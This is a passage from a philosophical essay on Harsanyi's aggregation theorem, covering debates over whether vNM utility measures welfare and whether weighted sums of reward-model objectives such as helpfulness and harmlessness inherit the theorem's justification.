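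She also assumes that each person's ranking orders lotteries by how good they are for that person, even if the person prefers them in a different order. Ann's VNM utility and her welfare then rank outcomes in the same order, but they may still differ on how much better one outcome is than another.

Greaves thinks Harsanyi clearly missed Sen's point, but she suggests a possible principled reason. He may have been an operationalist, someone who holds that a term has a definite meaning only if there is a procedure for measuring what it refers to. Economists could see how people's choices might reveal an order of preference, but found it much harder to see how anyone could observe that one improvement was twice as large as another. vNM theory offered a way to measure this through choices among lotteries. An operationalist would therefore take vNM utility as the only meaningful interval scale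 of welfare and would not understand what other scale Sen had in mind.

Greaves calls the opposite position primitivism, the view that a concept can be basic and that we can tell by intuition when it applies. Sen's appeal to introspection fits this description. Greaves rejects both operationalism and primitivism. Operationalism would rule out good scientific terms such as "mass" and "force", which physicists cannot define one at a time by separate measurements. Primitivism has no way to exclude meaningless questions. Suppose someone asks whether the Prime Minister's house is "blorg", a word with no other use. The question has no answer, and claiming to know the answer by introspection would not give it one.

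She proposes that the meaning of "welfare" was partly indeterminate, at least before the 1940s. She compares it with "twice as big" for cubes. Everyone agrees which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume. Whether a package that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide depends on which meaning we choose. Similarly, people may have agreed about which lives go better without settling what would make one improvement twice as large as another.

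A second comparison comes from physics. Newtonians held that momentum is mass times velocity, and that mass does not depend on velocity. According to special relativity, no quantity satisfies both claims. Rest mass satisfies only the second, and relativistic mass satisfies only the first. Greaves follows the philosopher Hartry Field, who argued that the Newtonian word "mass" did not refer definitely to either quantity. A modern textbook that defines mass as rest mass therefore makes the old word more precise rather than getting its meaning wrong.

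Greaves compares three hypotheses about "welfare". All three assume that welfare is measured on an interval scale with comparable units and ranks outcomes in the same order as vNM utility.

| What "welfare" referred to | What Harsanyi achieved, if his premises are true |
|---|---|
| A scale with the same curvature as vNM utility | He proved weighted utilitarianism |
| A scale with a different curvature | He proved that weighted utilitarianism is false |
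| No single scale, but several candidates, some with the curvature of vNM utility and some without | He made the word more precise, and proved weighted utilitarianism in that sense |

The square-root example shows how the second row can arise, since no positive weights on Ann's and Bob's welfare reproduce the observer's ranking of all outcomes. Greaves thinks the third hypothesis is probably true. On her account, Harsanyi deserves criticism for not saying that he was choosing a meaning for "welfare", but he did not overlook a fact about welfare, because there was no definite fact to overlook.

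### Other ways to fix the scale

The choice between these hypotheses depends partly on whether there are other plausible scales. Simply squaring vNM utilities gives another scale, but such a scale is still defined in terms of vNM utility. Greaves knew of only three attempts to define a scale of welfare without using vNM utility.

One of them counts steps of happiness. It assumes that welfare is happiness and that only finitely many levels of happiness lie between any two levels. The difference between two levels is then the number of steps from one to the other, so if three levels lie between them, the difference is four. Francis Edgeworth explored a version of this idea in 1881. Greaves considers its assumptions very doubtful.

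Another proposal bases the scale on a physical quantity in the brain. If a person's happiness depends on how many neurons of some type fire per second, or on the concentration of a hormone, that number could measure welfare. As far as Greaves knows, neuroscience has not established whether any such quantity exists.

The remaining attempt uses mathematics similar to that of vNM theory but does not involve lotteries. Suppose the goodness of a life depends on several things, such as health, education and housing, and the value of an improvement in one never depends on the others. Under some further conditions, we can represent the ranking of lives as a sum with one term for each of these things, and the total has an interval scale. Greaves does not find this independence plausible for this list, since better health may well make a good education more valuable. To use this approach, someone would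 have to find a list for which the independence holds.

More recently, Dietrich (2022) argues in *Welfare vs. Utility* that natural working hypotheses lead to a measure of individual welfare that differs from vNM utility. This measure is based on purely ordinal evidence, such as people's choices or their own reports of when they are better off. If Dietrich is right, vNM utility loses much of its appeal for operationalists, because it is not the only interval scale they can derive from observable comparisons.

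To decide between candidates, Greaves uses a common theory of how words get their meanings. On this theory, a good interpretation makes most of what speakers say true, or at least reasonable for them to believe, and avoids artificial meanings designed for that purpose. She thinks the aim of making what speakers say true or reasonable favours vNM utility. Its scale comes from judgments about which lotteries are better, so the size of a difference has some connection with how much it matters. A scale that counts steps of happiness might lack this connection. There could be many tiny steps between two very happy states and only a few between two miserable ones, even if most people would call the two improvements equal.

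The second consideration may favour a physical scale, since the rate at which neurons fire is a natural quantity. The same consideration counts against squared utilities, which seem more artificial than the utilities themselves. Greaves concludes that the hypothesis of a different curvature is the least plausible of the three, but she calls her discussion sketchy and somewhat inconclusive.

### Testing Greaves's argument

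Greaves's defence requires "welfare" to have already meant more than an order, but not to have fixed an exact scale. If the word gave only an order, Harsanyi's definition introduced a new quantity instead of making an existing one more precise. Broome doubts that we have a clear intuitive concept of how much better one thing is than another. Greaves answers that people commonly compare gains in welfare, as when they say that an extra hundred dollars does more for a person who can barely afford food than for someone who is comfortably off. This is a good reply, and it also supports her claim of indeterminacy, because such comparisons are compatible with many curves relating welfare to income. If Ann's welfare is the square root of her income and her vNM utility is the fourth root, an extra hundred dollars adds more to both when she is poor than when she is rich.

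The vNM scale must also be one of the meanings that ordinary usage allowed for "welfare", because, as Greaves accepts, a definition cannot make a word more precise if it contradicts something that was definitely true before. In the square-root example, many people would say that 4 units of welfare for certain could be just as good for Ann as an even chance of 16 or 0. If welfare is measured on the vNM scale, this is impossible by definition, because a lottery is then exactly as good for Ann as its expected welfare for certain, which here is 8 units. If ordinary speakers could coherently describe Ann as cautious about her own welfare, that is some reason to think they did not mean anything like vNM utility.

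Greaves could reply that the description of Ann only seems to have a definite meaning, like the question about cubes that are twice as big. But the description is true on some of the scales her hypothesis allows, including any on which vNM utility is the square root of welfare, and false on the scale Harsanyi chose. So her reply works only if the description was indeterminate, neither definitely true nor definitely false, before Harsanyi chose his scale. That is possible, but her general case for indeterminacy does not establish it.

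If Greaves is right that the word "welfare" was indeterminate, other people could choose other meanings just as legitimately, as physics textbooks have done with mass. Someone who defined welfare by counting steps of happiness could accept all of Harsanyi's premises, apply his theorem and find that the observer is a prioritarian. Greaves herself says Harsanyi discovered that utilitarianism is true when made precise in one particular way. This is a real result, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to maximise total happiness on a different scale.

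A definition also adds nothing to the argument for the ranking. In the square-root example, a rise from 0 to 4 for Ann counts as much as a rise from 4 to 16 for Bob, since each adds 2 units of utility. Harsanyi's definition makes these equal gains in welfare, up to the choice of units, but they would count equally without it. They count equally because of the vNM conditions, Pareto indifference and the observer's equal weights, so anyone who doubts that they should has to dispute one of these.

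The definition also does not apply to welfare as other people measure it. If a hospital estimates its patients' welfare from their reports of pain, the theorem does not justify adding those estimates. The hospital would need evidence that the estimates have the same curvature as the patients' vNM utilities, as well as a way to compare units between patients.

Fleurbaey and Mongin try to show, by adding premises to Harsanyi's, that welfare and vNM utility have the same curvature. Greaves thinks they make the same mistake as Sen and Weymark. Her objection depends on the claim that welfare has no definite scale apart from vNM utility, which would leave Fleurbaey and Mongin's symbols for welfare uninterpreted. If someone can specify a scale of welfare without using lotteries, the symbols have a meaning, and we can ask whether the added premises are true.

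## What would make the utilities in the theorem measure welfare?

The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem would measure welfare if each person's vNM utility matched their welfare in everything except unit and zero point. Sen and Weymark pointed out that Harsanyi's premises do not guarantee this, so a further premise has to link utility to welfare. Philosophers and economists have proposed several. Most concern curvature, and those that do leave the comparability of units between people to a separate argument.

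### Bernoulli's hypothesis

The most direct link is a claim about risk. **Bernoulli's hypothesis**, which John Broome named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, says that one lottery is better for a person than another exactly when it gives them a higher expected amount of welfare. Suppose this is true of Ann, and that she ranks lotteries by how good they are for her. Her expected welfare then ranks lotteries exactly as her expected utility does, which makes her welfare one of her vNM utilities. All vNM utilities for the same ranking differ only in unit and zero point, so

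v = c × welfare + d

for some positive number c and some number d. If the same is true of Bob, Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities is also a weighted sum of welfare.

Ann does not fit the hypothesis in the square-root example, because she finds 4 units of welfare for certain exactly as good as a coin flip between 16 and 0. In *Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?* (in Fleurbaey et al., eds., 2008), Broome calls the hypothesis implausible on the face of it. The hypothesis implies that people should be neutral about risks to their own welfare, when a safer option with lower expected welfare might be better.

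Broome therefore keeps the hypothesis separate from the theorem. In *Utilitarianism and expected utility* (1987), he reinterpreted the theorem as a result about what is good and asked how far it supports its apparently utilitarian conclusion. *Weighing Goods* (1991) develops this version, replacing each person's preferences with a ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person, and the observer's preferences with a ranking by how good they are overall. Pareto indifference becomes the principle that lotteries equally good for everyone are equally good overall. If Bob prefers something that is bad for him, his preference no longer counts in its favour. The mathematics is unchanged, so a weighted sum of personal utilities still represents the overall ranking.

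These premises concern which lotteries are better, not how much better they are. This matters because, as Broome explains in *General and Personal Good*, the theorem connects utilitarianism with risk neutrality about welfare, and prioritarianism with risk aversion about welfare. If Ann and Bob ranked lotteries by expected welfare instead of the expected square root of welfare, an observer who weighted them equally would rank (16, 0) above (5, 5).

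### The most natural scale

Broome nevertheless defends Harsanyi on curvature. He is "not convinced by the standard objection", as he calls Sen and Weymark's argument. Suppose Ann is indifferent between a middling outcome for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of a good outcome and a two-thirds chance of a bad one. For her, one chance of rising from middling to good offsets two chances of falling from middling to bad. Broome suggests that we should therefore count the rise as twice as large as the fall. Applying this reasoning to all her gambles produces her vNM scale.

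In the square-root example, the three outcomes could have welfare levels of 9, 1 and 0. Ann's utilities for them are 3, 1 and 0, so on the vNM scale the rise from the middle outcome to the best is twice the fall from the middle outcome to the worst. On the separate welfare scale, the rise is eight times the fall.

Broome compares the gamble to weighing objects on a balance. Measuring in pounds is convenient because we can add the numbers to work out which objects balance. For example, two one-pound objects balance one two-pound object. We could record the cube of each weight instead, but then two objects marked 1 would balance an object marked 8. Broome thinks vNM utility is a natural measure of welfare for a similar reason, though he accepts that preferences alone do not force us to use it.

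His defence depends on the absence of a rival scale. He says that if we had a clear idea of amounts of welfare before constructing a scale, we could use it to reject vNM utility as a measure of welfare, but he doubts that we do. He answers the worry about risk in the same way. If we construct the scale from a person's attitude to gambles, that person is by definition neutral about risks to their own welfare.

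Broome is therefore only partly a critic of Harsanyi. He agrees with the critics that Bernoulli's hypothesis needs a separate argument, but he thinks that a utilitarian who bases welfare on preferences can give one. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, also reads him as defending Harsanyi on this point while finding other parts of the argument problematic. But in *Lessons from economics*, Broome argues that the word "utility" is ambiguous and that using it to mean wellbeing leads to mistakes.

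### What mixing lotteries adds

The appeal to naturalness has a more formal counterpart, which Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, attributes to Broome and Mathias Risse. Sen and Weymark had treated vNM theory as being only about a ranking. In an earlier version of *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark describes Broome's reply, which is that a ranking is not a complete description of preferences in the theory. The theory also includes an operation, mixing, which combines two lotteries into a third. Suppose we require the number for a mixture of lotteries p and q, with probability t of p, to be the average of their numbers:

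U(mixture) = t U(p) + (1 − t) U(q).

Of the numbers that represent Ann's ranking, only her vNM utilities meet this requirement; their squares, for example, do not. On this view, vNM theory is cardinal, meaning it supplies an interval scale and not just an order.

Weymark accepts that he and Sen had ignored the mixing operation, but denies that it gives a compelling ethical reason to use this scale. He argues that their criticism extends to the fuller description of the theory. The example suggests how this could work, since squared utilities can also represent mixing, by a different rule:

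U(mixture) = (t √U(p) + (1 − t) √U(q))².

For the coin flip between 16 and 0 units of welfare, this gives (½ × 4 + ½ × 0)² = 4, as it should. The rule is more awkward than averaging, but it describes the same preferences, so Weymark's original objection still applies.

Choosing a scale matters most to a utilitarian who has decided to maximise total welfare but not how to measure it. If she uses vNM utilities, she will choose (5, 5) over (16, 0). If she uses their squares, she will choose (16, 0). Broome accepts that naturalness then has moral consequences, and says that the preference-based utilitarian intends this. But pounds are better than cubed pounds only because they make the arithmetic easier, and this seems a poor reason to give Ann 5 units of welfare instead of 16. According to Fleurbaey and his co-editors, Weymark accepts naturalness as a reason for choosing a scale to describe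 behaviour, but not for choosing one to use in ethics. Weymark seems right. If no other scale has a better claim, the question of which scale to use in ethics may be open.

Broome (1992), in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, looks for more support by combining several contexts in which we weigh goods, including across people and across times in a life. A scale that works in all of them would be less arbitrary than one based on gambles alone. But a critic could still say that in every context we are adding up a curved function of welfare.

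Risse's 2002 defence of Harsanyi also includes an account of welfare, which Daskal describes as based on idealized desires. This account defines welfare independently of people's actual preferences. But if idealized desires only rank outcomes, the question of which scale to use comes up again.

### Comparing units between people

Broome's argument about curvature does not make Ann's units comparable with Bob's, and he thinks a utilitarianism based only on preferences fails at this point.

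Harsanyi hoped to solve the problem with **extended preferences**, which are preferences about being a particular person, with that person's characteristics, in a particular outcome. Someone who can rank lotteries over all such lives has a single vNM scale that covers both Ann's possible lives and Bob's, so a difference of one means the same for either. But this is one person's scale, and Broome sees no reason why everyone's should agree. He values philosophy more than economics, so he would rather have a philosopher's life and character than an economist's, while many economists may prefer the opposite.

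Harsanyi argued that such differences have causes, and that if we include the causes in the lives being compared, everyone's extended preferences will coincide. Broome replies that this does not follow. Suppose people value philosophy or economics because of their star signs. If we add star signs to the description of each life, people may have different preferences about those too.

Broome also points out that Harsanyi did not rely only on preferences in practice. To compare his own benefit from a new car with a friend's benefit from a new sailboat, Harsanyi proposed asking what utility he would get from the boat if he had his friend's hobby and sailing skill. On Broome's reading, Harsanyi is estimating how much the boat would benefit him, so the benefit must exist before he forms the preference.

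Ken Binmore has suggested that social evolution will make people's extended preferences agree. On his theory, people will come to treat the preferences of those with more bargaining power as stronger. Broome answers that this might explain what people will believe about welfare, but would not show that those beliefs are correct. He concludes that comparing people's welfare requires a theory of welfare that does not rest on preferences alone. He would keep Harsanyi's formal arguments and drop the assumption that preferences determine what is good.

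### Comparing improvements directly

We could also ask people to compare improvements without mentioning lotteries. Ann might say, for any four outcomes x, y, z and w, whether moving from y to x is at least as big an improvement as moving from w to z. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, traces the mathematics of such comparisons to Franz Alt's work of 1936. Under certain conditions, there are numbers u* such that the first improvement is at least as big exactly when

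u*(x) − u*(y) ≥ u*(z) − u*(w).

One condition is that if moving from y to x is exactly as big an improvement as moving from w to z, then moving from z to x is exactly as big an improvement as moving from w to y. In Hosoya's version, which assumes no gaps between outcomes, the numbers are unique except for their unit and zero point, so they form an interval scale that does not depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

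To link this scale to vNM utility, one can add a **connecting axiom**. It says that a coin flip between x and y is at least as good as one between z and w exactly when the improvement from z to x is at least as big as the improvement from y to w. In vNM utilities, the comparison of coin flips is

½v(x) + ½v(y) ≥ ½v(z) + ½v(w),

which rearranges to v(x) − v(z) ≥ v(w) − v(y). By the axiom, this holds exactly when u*(x) − u*(z) ≥ u*(w) − u*(y). So v and u* put all differences in the same order, and since the differences determine the scale, v and u* must agree up to unit and zero point.

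Fleurbaey and Mongin report that Mongin developed this strategy in 2002, after Weymark had suggested it in 1991. They now think it begs the question as an argument for Harsanyi's position, because the axiom leads too directly to the conclusion. The square-root example shows why. Ann finds a coin flip between 16 and 0 exactly as good as 4 for certain. The axiom then implies that moving from 4 to 16 is as big an improvement for her as moving from 0 to 4. If she thinks the move from 4 to 16 is three times as big an improvement, she violates the axiom but none of the vNM conditions. Anyone who believes people can be cautious about their own welfare will therefore reject the axiom. The axiom may still be true, but its supporters need a reason to accept it other than that it produces the right scale.

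Fleurbaey and Mongin also point out that most economists would not accept strength of preference as a basic notion, because they define preference through choice. According to Fleurbaey and his co-editors, Broome uses such a notion in *Weighing Goods*, where he adds a ranking of strengths of preference to the ranking of lotteries.

In 1999, Charles Harvey removed lotteries from the aggregation theorem. In Hosoya's version of the result, the main premise is that if two changes are equally big improvements for every person, they are equally big improvements overall. Together with a Pareto condition and some technical assumptions, this implies that the observer's u* is a weighted sum of the individuals' u*, with positive weights. If these numbers measure welfare in comparable units and the weights are equal, (16, 0) ranks above (5, 5), as a classical utilitarian would want. A prioritarian would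 reject the main premise because she thinks raising everyone from 0 to 4 does more good than raising everyone from 100 to 104, although each person gains 4 units either way.

Hosoya then proves that if Harvey's premises and Harsanyi's both hold, and any combination of individual welfare levels can occur together, each person's vNM utility equals their u* up to unit and zero point. He finds this paradoxical because neither set of premises seems to connect risk with the size of improvements, and he concludes that one of Harsanyi's axioms must be much stronger than it looks. The two scales coincide because two different sums have to rank outcomes in the same way. Fleurbaey and Mongin use the same idea.

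### Fleurbaey and Mongin's theorem

Sen complained that Harsanyi had no independent concept of welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin answer him by starting with one. They imagine a classical utilitarian who assigns Ann and Bob welfare numbers u1* and u2* in every outcome, on interval scales with a common unit. When outcomes are certain, she ranks them by the total, u1* + u2*. Each person's welfare and vNM utility put these outcomes in the same order, but may differ in curvature.

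The crucial premise, **Assumption H**, is that the utilitarian's ranking of outcomes that are certain can be extended to a ranking of all lotteries that meets the vNM conditions and Pareto indifference. The argument runs as follows.

1. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking has a vNM utility of the form b1 v1 + b2 v2, if we choose the zero points suitably.
2. For certain outcomes, this utility must give the same order as total welfare. So it equals f(u1* + u2*) for some increasing function f.
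3. Each person's vNM utility is an increasing function of their welfare, so we can write b1 v1 as f1(u1*) and b2 v2 as f2(u2*). With n people, and with z1, ..., zn for their welfare, we get f(z1 + ... + zn) = f1(z1) + ... + fn(zn).
4. Now raise Ann's welfare by an amount h and leave everyone else's alone. The right side of the equation rises by f1(z1 + h) − f1(z1), which does not depend on Bob's welfare. The left side must rise by the same amount whatever Bob's welfare is. But changing Bob's welfare changes the total, so adding h to total welfare must raise f by the same amount wherever the total starts.
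5. A continuous function with this property is a straight line, with some slope a. Adding h to Ann's welfare therefore always raises f1 by ah, so f1 is a straight line with the same slope. The same is true of everyone else's function.

The result for Ann is b1 v1 = a u1* + c1, where c1 is a constant. Her vNM utility therefore equals her welfare, except for the choice of unit and zero point, and the same is true for Bob. By Harsanyi's theorem, any other observer who meets its premises must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of expected welfare.

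Step 4 requires people's welfare to vary separately. Fleurbaey and Mongin note that this is easy with private goods, because throwing away some of Ann's goods lowers her welfare without affecting Bob's. If everything is a public good, people's preferences must be diverse enough. The short argument in steps 4 and 5 also assumes that any combination of welfare levels is possible. For less regular cases, Fleurbaey and Mongin rely on a 1987 theorem by Rado and Baker.

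Assumption H excludes the square-root example. Total welfare is 16 in both (16, 0) and (8, 8), so f must have the same value for both. But the square roots add up to 4 for (16, 0) and about 5.66 for (8, 8). Unequal weights do not help, because (16, 0) and (0, 16) also have the same total, so the weights must be equal. No function f satisfies the equation, so the utilitarian's ranking has no extension of the kind the assumption requires.

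Fleurbaey and Mongin deny that this assumption also begs the question. They argue that all the assumptions together imply that vNM utility measures welfare, but no single one does. They add that Harsanyi imposed the vNM conditions and Pareto indifference on every social observer, so he could hardly exempt a utilitarian. This is a fair reply on Harsanyi's behalf, but another utilitarian might rank lotteries by expected total welfare even if Ann and Bob are cautious. She would prefer a coin flip between (16, 0) and (0, 16) to (4, 4) for certain, although Ann and Bob are both indifferent. Her ranking meets the vNM conditions but violates Pareto indifference.

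Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that people can avoid their conclusion by rejecting one of Harsanyi's conditions, and they call some objections to those conditions weighty. The theorem therefore shows that someone who accepts both classical utilitarianism and Harsanyi's premises must also accept that vNM utility measures welfare. Someone who is sure that the vNM utility and welfare scales differ in curvature can use the theorem to argue that classical utilitarianism and Harsanyi's premises conflict. Fleurbaey and Mongin present the theorem only as an answer to Sen and do not claim to have justified utilitarianism.

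*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the aggregation theorem could not guarantee equal weights without giving the scale of the utilities a cardinal meaning. Fleurbaey and Mongin's welfare numbers have such a meaning, and a common unit, because the imagined utilitarian supplied both. The weights are then equal if the observer is indifferent to swapping Ann's and Bob's welfare, but that indifference is an additional premise about impartiality.

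In 2020, David McCarthy, Kalle Mikkola and Teruji Thomas published a theorem that does not need a numerical scale. They start with a single ranking of the prospects a person might face. It applies to everyone, so it already includes comparisons between people. Without assuming the vNM conditions, they prove that society should rank lotteries as an individual with an equal chance of being each person would. To compare (16, 0) with (5, 5), we compare an even chance of 16 or 0 with 5 for certain. A cautious ranking places (5, 5) higher and a risk-neutral one places (16, 0) higher, so the theorem does not settle whether society should maximise total welfare.

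The table lists the premises that aim to connect the theorem, or a version of it, with welfare.

| Added premise | What it delivers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli's hypothesis: people's good depends on expected welfare | vNM utility measures each person's welfare | Why caution about welfare is ruled out; comparisons between people |
| Numbers for mixtures of lotteries must be averages | vNM utility is the only acceptable scale | Why that scale matters ethically; comparisons between people |
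| Connecting axiom: comparisons of coin flips match comparisons of improvements | vNM utility measures the size of improvements | Why anyone who doubts the conclusion should accept the axiom; comparisons between people |
| Harvey's premise: improvements equally big for everyone are equally big overall | A weighted sum based on improvements, without lotteries | Whether equal gains matter equally at every level; equal weights |
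| Assumption H: a utilitarian ranking can be extended to lotteries under Harsanyi's conditions | vNM utility measures welfare, and observers who meet Harsanyi's premises use a weighted sum of it | Where the comparable welfare numbers come from; whether to accept Harsanyi's conditions; equal weights |

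## Can objectives stand in for Harsanyi's individuals?

Objectives can stand in for individuals in the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem, but they have no welfare to add up. A weighted sum of reward-model scores puts objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness in the place of people, who can be better or worse off. Machine-learning researchers have made this substitution in several ways and drawn different conclusions from it.

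### How machine-learning researchers use the theorem

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, asked what a system should do after learning two conflicting reward functions for the same person. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast, but her past choices suggest that she prefers cake. Their simplest method, Additive, adds a fixed multiple of one reward function to the other. They link it to Harsanyi's theorem, which they say suggests that, if the utility functions are correct, "maximizing a fixed linear combination of utility functions results in Pareto-optimal outcomes".

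An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative scores higher on one utility function and at least as high on all the others. The quoted claim is true when the weights are positive. An alternative that scored higher on one function and no lower on the rest would have a higher weighted sum, so maximising the sum would never select the inferior outcome. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) also uses this fact, and credits it to an optimisation textbook instead of Harsanyi.

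Harsanyi's theorem derives a weighted sum from premises about rankings, which is different from showing that a weighted sum leads to Pareto-optimal outcomes. The difference matters because many formulas lead to such outcomes. *Projection Optimization* (2025) applies the idea of a social welfare function, from social choice theory, to the objectives of a language model. It considers a family of formulas that includes the weighted sum and notes that they yield Pareto-optimal results when rewards are positive. Pareto optimality alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the sum.

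Alice's two reward functions also differ from Harsanyi's individuals because they are both evidence about one person's wishes. If they conflict, at least one is wrong, whereas Ann and Bob can want different things without either being mistaken. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give an example in which an assistant must book Alice a flight. The four options cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours, respectively. One reward function counts an hour as nine times as bad as a dollar, and the other does the reverse. Their sum counts an hour and a dollar as equally bad, so it selects the five-hour flight for $2. The paper instead recommends keeping all four flights open and asking Alice. It includes Additive, the method of summing the reward functions, only as a baseline, and this method fails most of the paper's tests.

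*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) explicitly states the theorem for objectives. The rankings may belong to several people or be "preferences representing a single individual's competing interests". Pitis gives the example of an agent that values work and play. Playing is worth 0.5 today and loses half its value with each day of delay, while working is worth 0.3 today and loses a tenth of its value per day. Pitis writes that adding the two values is "actually implied by some mild and appealing assumptions about preferences".

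Under the sum, working every day is worth 3, playing every day is worth 1, and playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.2. The agent therefore plays today, but it faces the same comparison each day, so it keeps playing and ends up with the plan worth 1. Pitis proves that if objectives can discount the future at different rates, no overall ranking can satisfy the vNM conditions and Pareto indifference while also keeping today's preferences about tomorrow consistent with tomorrow's preferences. This problem does not arise for a reward model that scores a whole response at once, but it shows that premises that look harmless for each objective alone can conflict when we combine several.

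In three other papers, the individuals are people, so the researchers don't need to claim that an objective has interests. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) argues that a linear combination of group members' utility functions is inappropriate when the members hold different beliefs. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites the theorem to support adding up the utilities of a language model's users. In *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), which is about allocating resources such as road space and electricity, Hall, Zhang and colleagues credit Harsanyi with deriving a weighted sum for a society of individuals, "with interpersonal comparisons entering through the weights".

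### Skalse and Abate's theorem

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a version of the theorem for agents that take a series of actions and receive several rewards after each one. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state of the environment and the current action, and not on anything earlier. The agent's return on a reward is the total it collects over time, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose some rule uses the expected returns on k rewards to rank every policy. If any single Markovian reward ranks the policies in the same order, then there are weights w1, ..., wk for which the reward

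R(s, a) = w1 R1(s, a) + ... + wk Rk(s, a)

does so too, where s is the state and a is the action.

Skalse and Abate call this result "analogous to Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorem". A complete sequence of states and actions corresponds to an outcome, and a policy to a lottery over such sequences. The return on each reward is one individual's utility, and the return on the single reward is the observer's. But there may be infinitely many sequences, and policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them. Harsanyi's theorem can fail under those conditions, so Skalse and Abate needed their own proof.

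They present the result as a limitation of single rewards, not as support for weighted sums. Most ways of trading off several objectives are not weighted sums, so no single Markovian reward can express them. They give four examples of such trade-offs.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a single reward can express it |
|---|---|---|
| LexMax | By expected return on the first reward, with later rewards breaking ties | Any two rewards that distinguish between policies rank them in the same or exactly opposite orders |
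| MaxMin | By the lowest of the expected returns | One reward's expected return is never above any other's |
| MaxSat | By how many rewards reach a set threshold | Each threshold is met by every policy or by none |
| ConSat | By the first reward until it reaches a threshold, then by the second | The two rewards rank policies identically, or the threshold never separates policies |

ConSat resembles a natural instruction to make a language model harmless enough, then as helpful as possible. Only harmlessness affects the ranking below the threshold, and only helpfulness affects it above. No fixed pair of weights can produce this ranking, because each weight would have to be positive on one side of the threshold and zero on the other.

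MaxMin ranks options by the lower of their expected scores, just as the observer ranked lotteries by the lower of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities, and it violates independence here too. In the locked-door example, it assigns 0 to both response A, the full lock-picking instructions, and response C, the refusal, but 1 to a coin flip between them. It also ranks the coin flip above the compromise response B, whose lower score is 0.9, so it is not obviously better than the sum.

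How much these results constrain a developer depends on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate reasonably require the single reward to rank all policies correctly, because training often fails to find the best policy and the order of the others then matters. If the reward only had to make one desired policy the best, some reward would do this for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. A developer who cares only about the policy that training produces may therefore find that a suitable single reward exists even for a task in the table.

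### What the mathematics allows

Harsanyi's own theorem is enough for a single prompt. If developers cap the length of responses, there are finitely many, and a policy can in principle produce any lottery over them. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) covers many prompts by treating a language model as a list of lotteries, one for each prompt. It shows that a ranking of language models meets the four vNM conditions exactly when each response to each prompt can be assigned a number so that models with a higher total of expected numbers across prompts rank higher. So the mathematics allows rankings of policies by helpfulness or harmlessness, and ranking policies by their average score always satisfies the vNM conditions.

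The theorem's premises are too easy to satisfy. A developer who already ranks policies by a weighted sum of average scores meets all of them, and the theorem's conclusion is then just the formula she started with. To learn anything from the theorem, she needs an overall ranking that she reached in some other way and a reason to accept Pareto indifference for it.

Even then the conclusion may be weak. As with the three ticket outcomes, Pareto indifference rules out no vNM ranking of the three responses to the locked-door prompt, and Peitler and Schlag point out that this happens whenever individual rankings are diverse enough. Consider a developer who values A at 1 and both B and C at 0. Her utility is

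−5.5 × helpfulness − 6 × harmlessness + 12.

She wants only the most helpful response, yet both weights are negative. Strong Pareto would exclude her, because she prefers a mixture of 55 percent A and 45 percent C to B, even though B is equally harmless and more helpful than the mixture is on average, but Harsanyi's original premises do not exclude her.

### Whose welfare is helpfulness?

When the individuals are people, the theorem has moral force because ignoring it can hurt them. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* considers a hypothetical AI that acts on everyone's preferences, and argues that any alternative to a weighted sum can lead it to make a choice "that is bad for every member of the population".

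Applied to objectives, the same warning would be that a choice was bad for helpfulness and bad for harmlessness. But an unhelpful response does not harm helpfulness itself. A developer who picks a response with low scores on both objectives has probably chosen badly, because of what the response does to users and other people. A weighted sum over objectives is therefore not a sum of welfare, even if it satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises. Bernoulli's hypothesis and the other premises that link utility to welfare cannot make it one, since helpfulness has no welfare for its score to match.

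Pareto indifference also loses its usual justification, which is that no one has a stake in the choice between two lotteries if everyone affected is indifferent between them. People may still have a stake in the choice between two policies that are equally helpful and equally harmless on average, because they may care which helpful responses are also harmful.

A defender of the sum could reply that each objective represents a group. Helpfulness would stand for users' interests, and harmlessness for those of third parties, such as the owner of a house that a burglar wants to enter. This reply is sensible and would bring welfare back into the argument, but it needs a good deal of support.

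Each objective would have to match one group. But bad advice can also harm users, for example by injuring someone who follows instructions about a lock. If annotators count that injury as harm, the harmlessness score covers some of the users' interests, and its weight no longer applies only to third parties.

The scores would also have to follow the groups' interests. An annotator who marks the more helpful of two responses judges the responses and doesn't directly see how anyone's life goes afterwards. Hall and colleagues face a milder form of this problem. In one of their examples, a grid operator must cut back the solar power that households feed into the network, and each household's cost is the amount cut multiplied by a number for how much the loss matters to it. Designers rarely know people's true costs and must use a proxy, so the paper examines whether ranking outcomes by the proxy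 agrees with ranking them by the true costs. A defender of reward-model sums would have to answer the same question for helpfulness scores.

Finally, the people in a group may disagree. Someone locked out of her own home and a burglar can send the same prompt. Before "users" can count as one individual, someone must decide how to weigh one user against another, which is the problem Harsanyi's theorem is about. If all of this succeeded, the total would be a weighted sum of people's utilities, and the argument would no longer depend on the objectives.

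### The coin-flip test

A better comparison for a sum over objectives is **multi-attribute utility theory**, which Peter Fishburn, Ralph Keeney, Howard Raiffa and others developed from the 1960s onwards. It concerns one decision maker whose options differ in several attributes, such as the cost and noise of an airport site. The theory gives conditions under which the decision maker's own vNM utility is a sum with one term for each attribute, without assuming that the attributes have interests.

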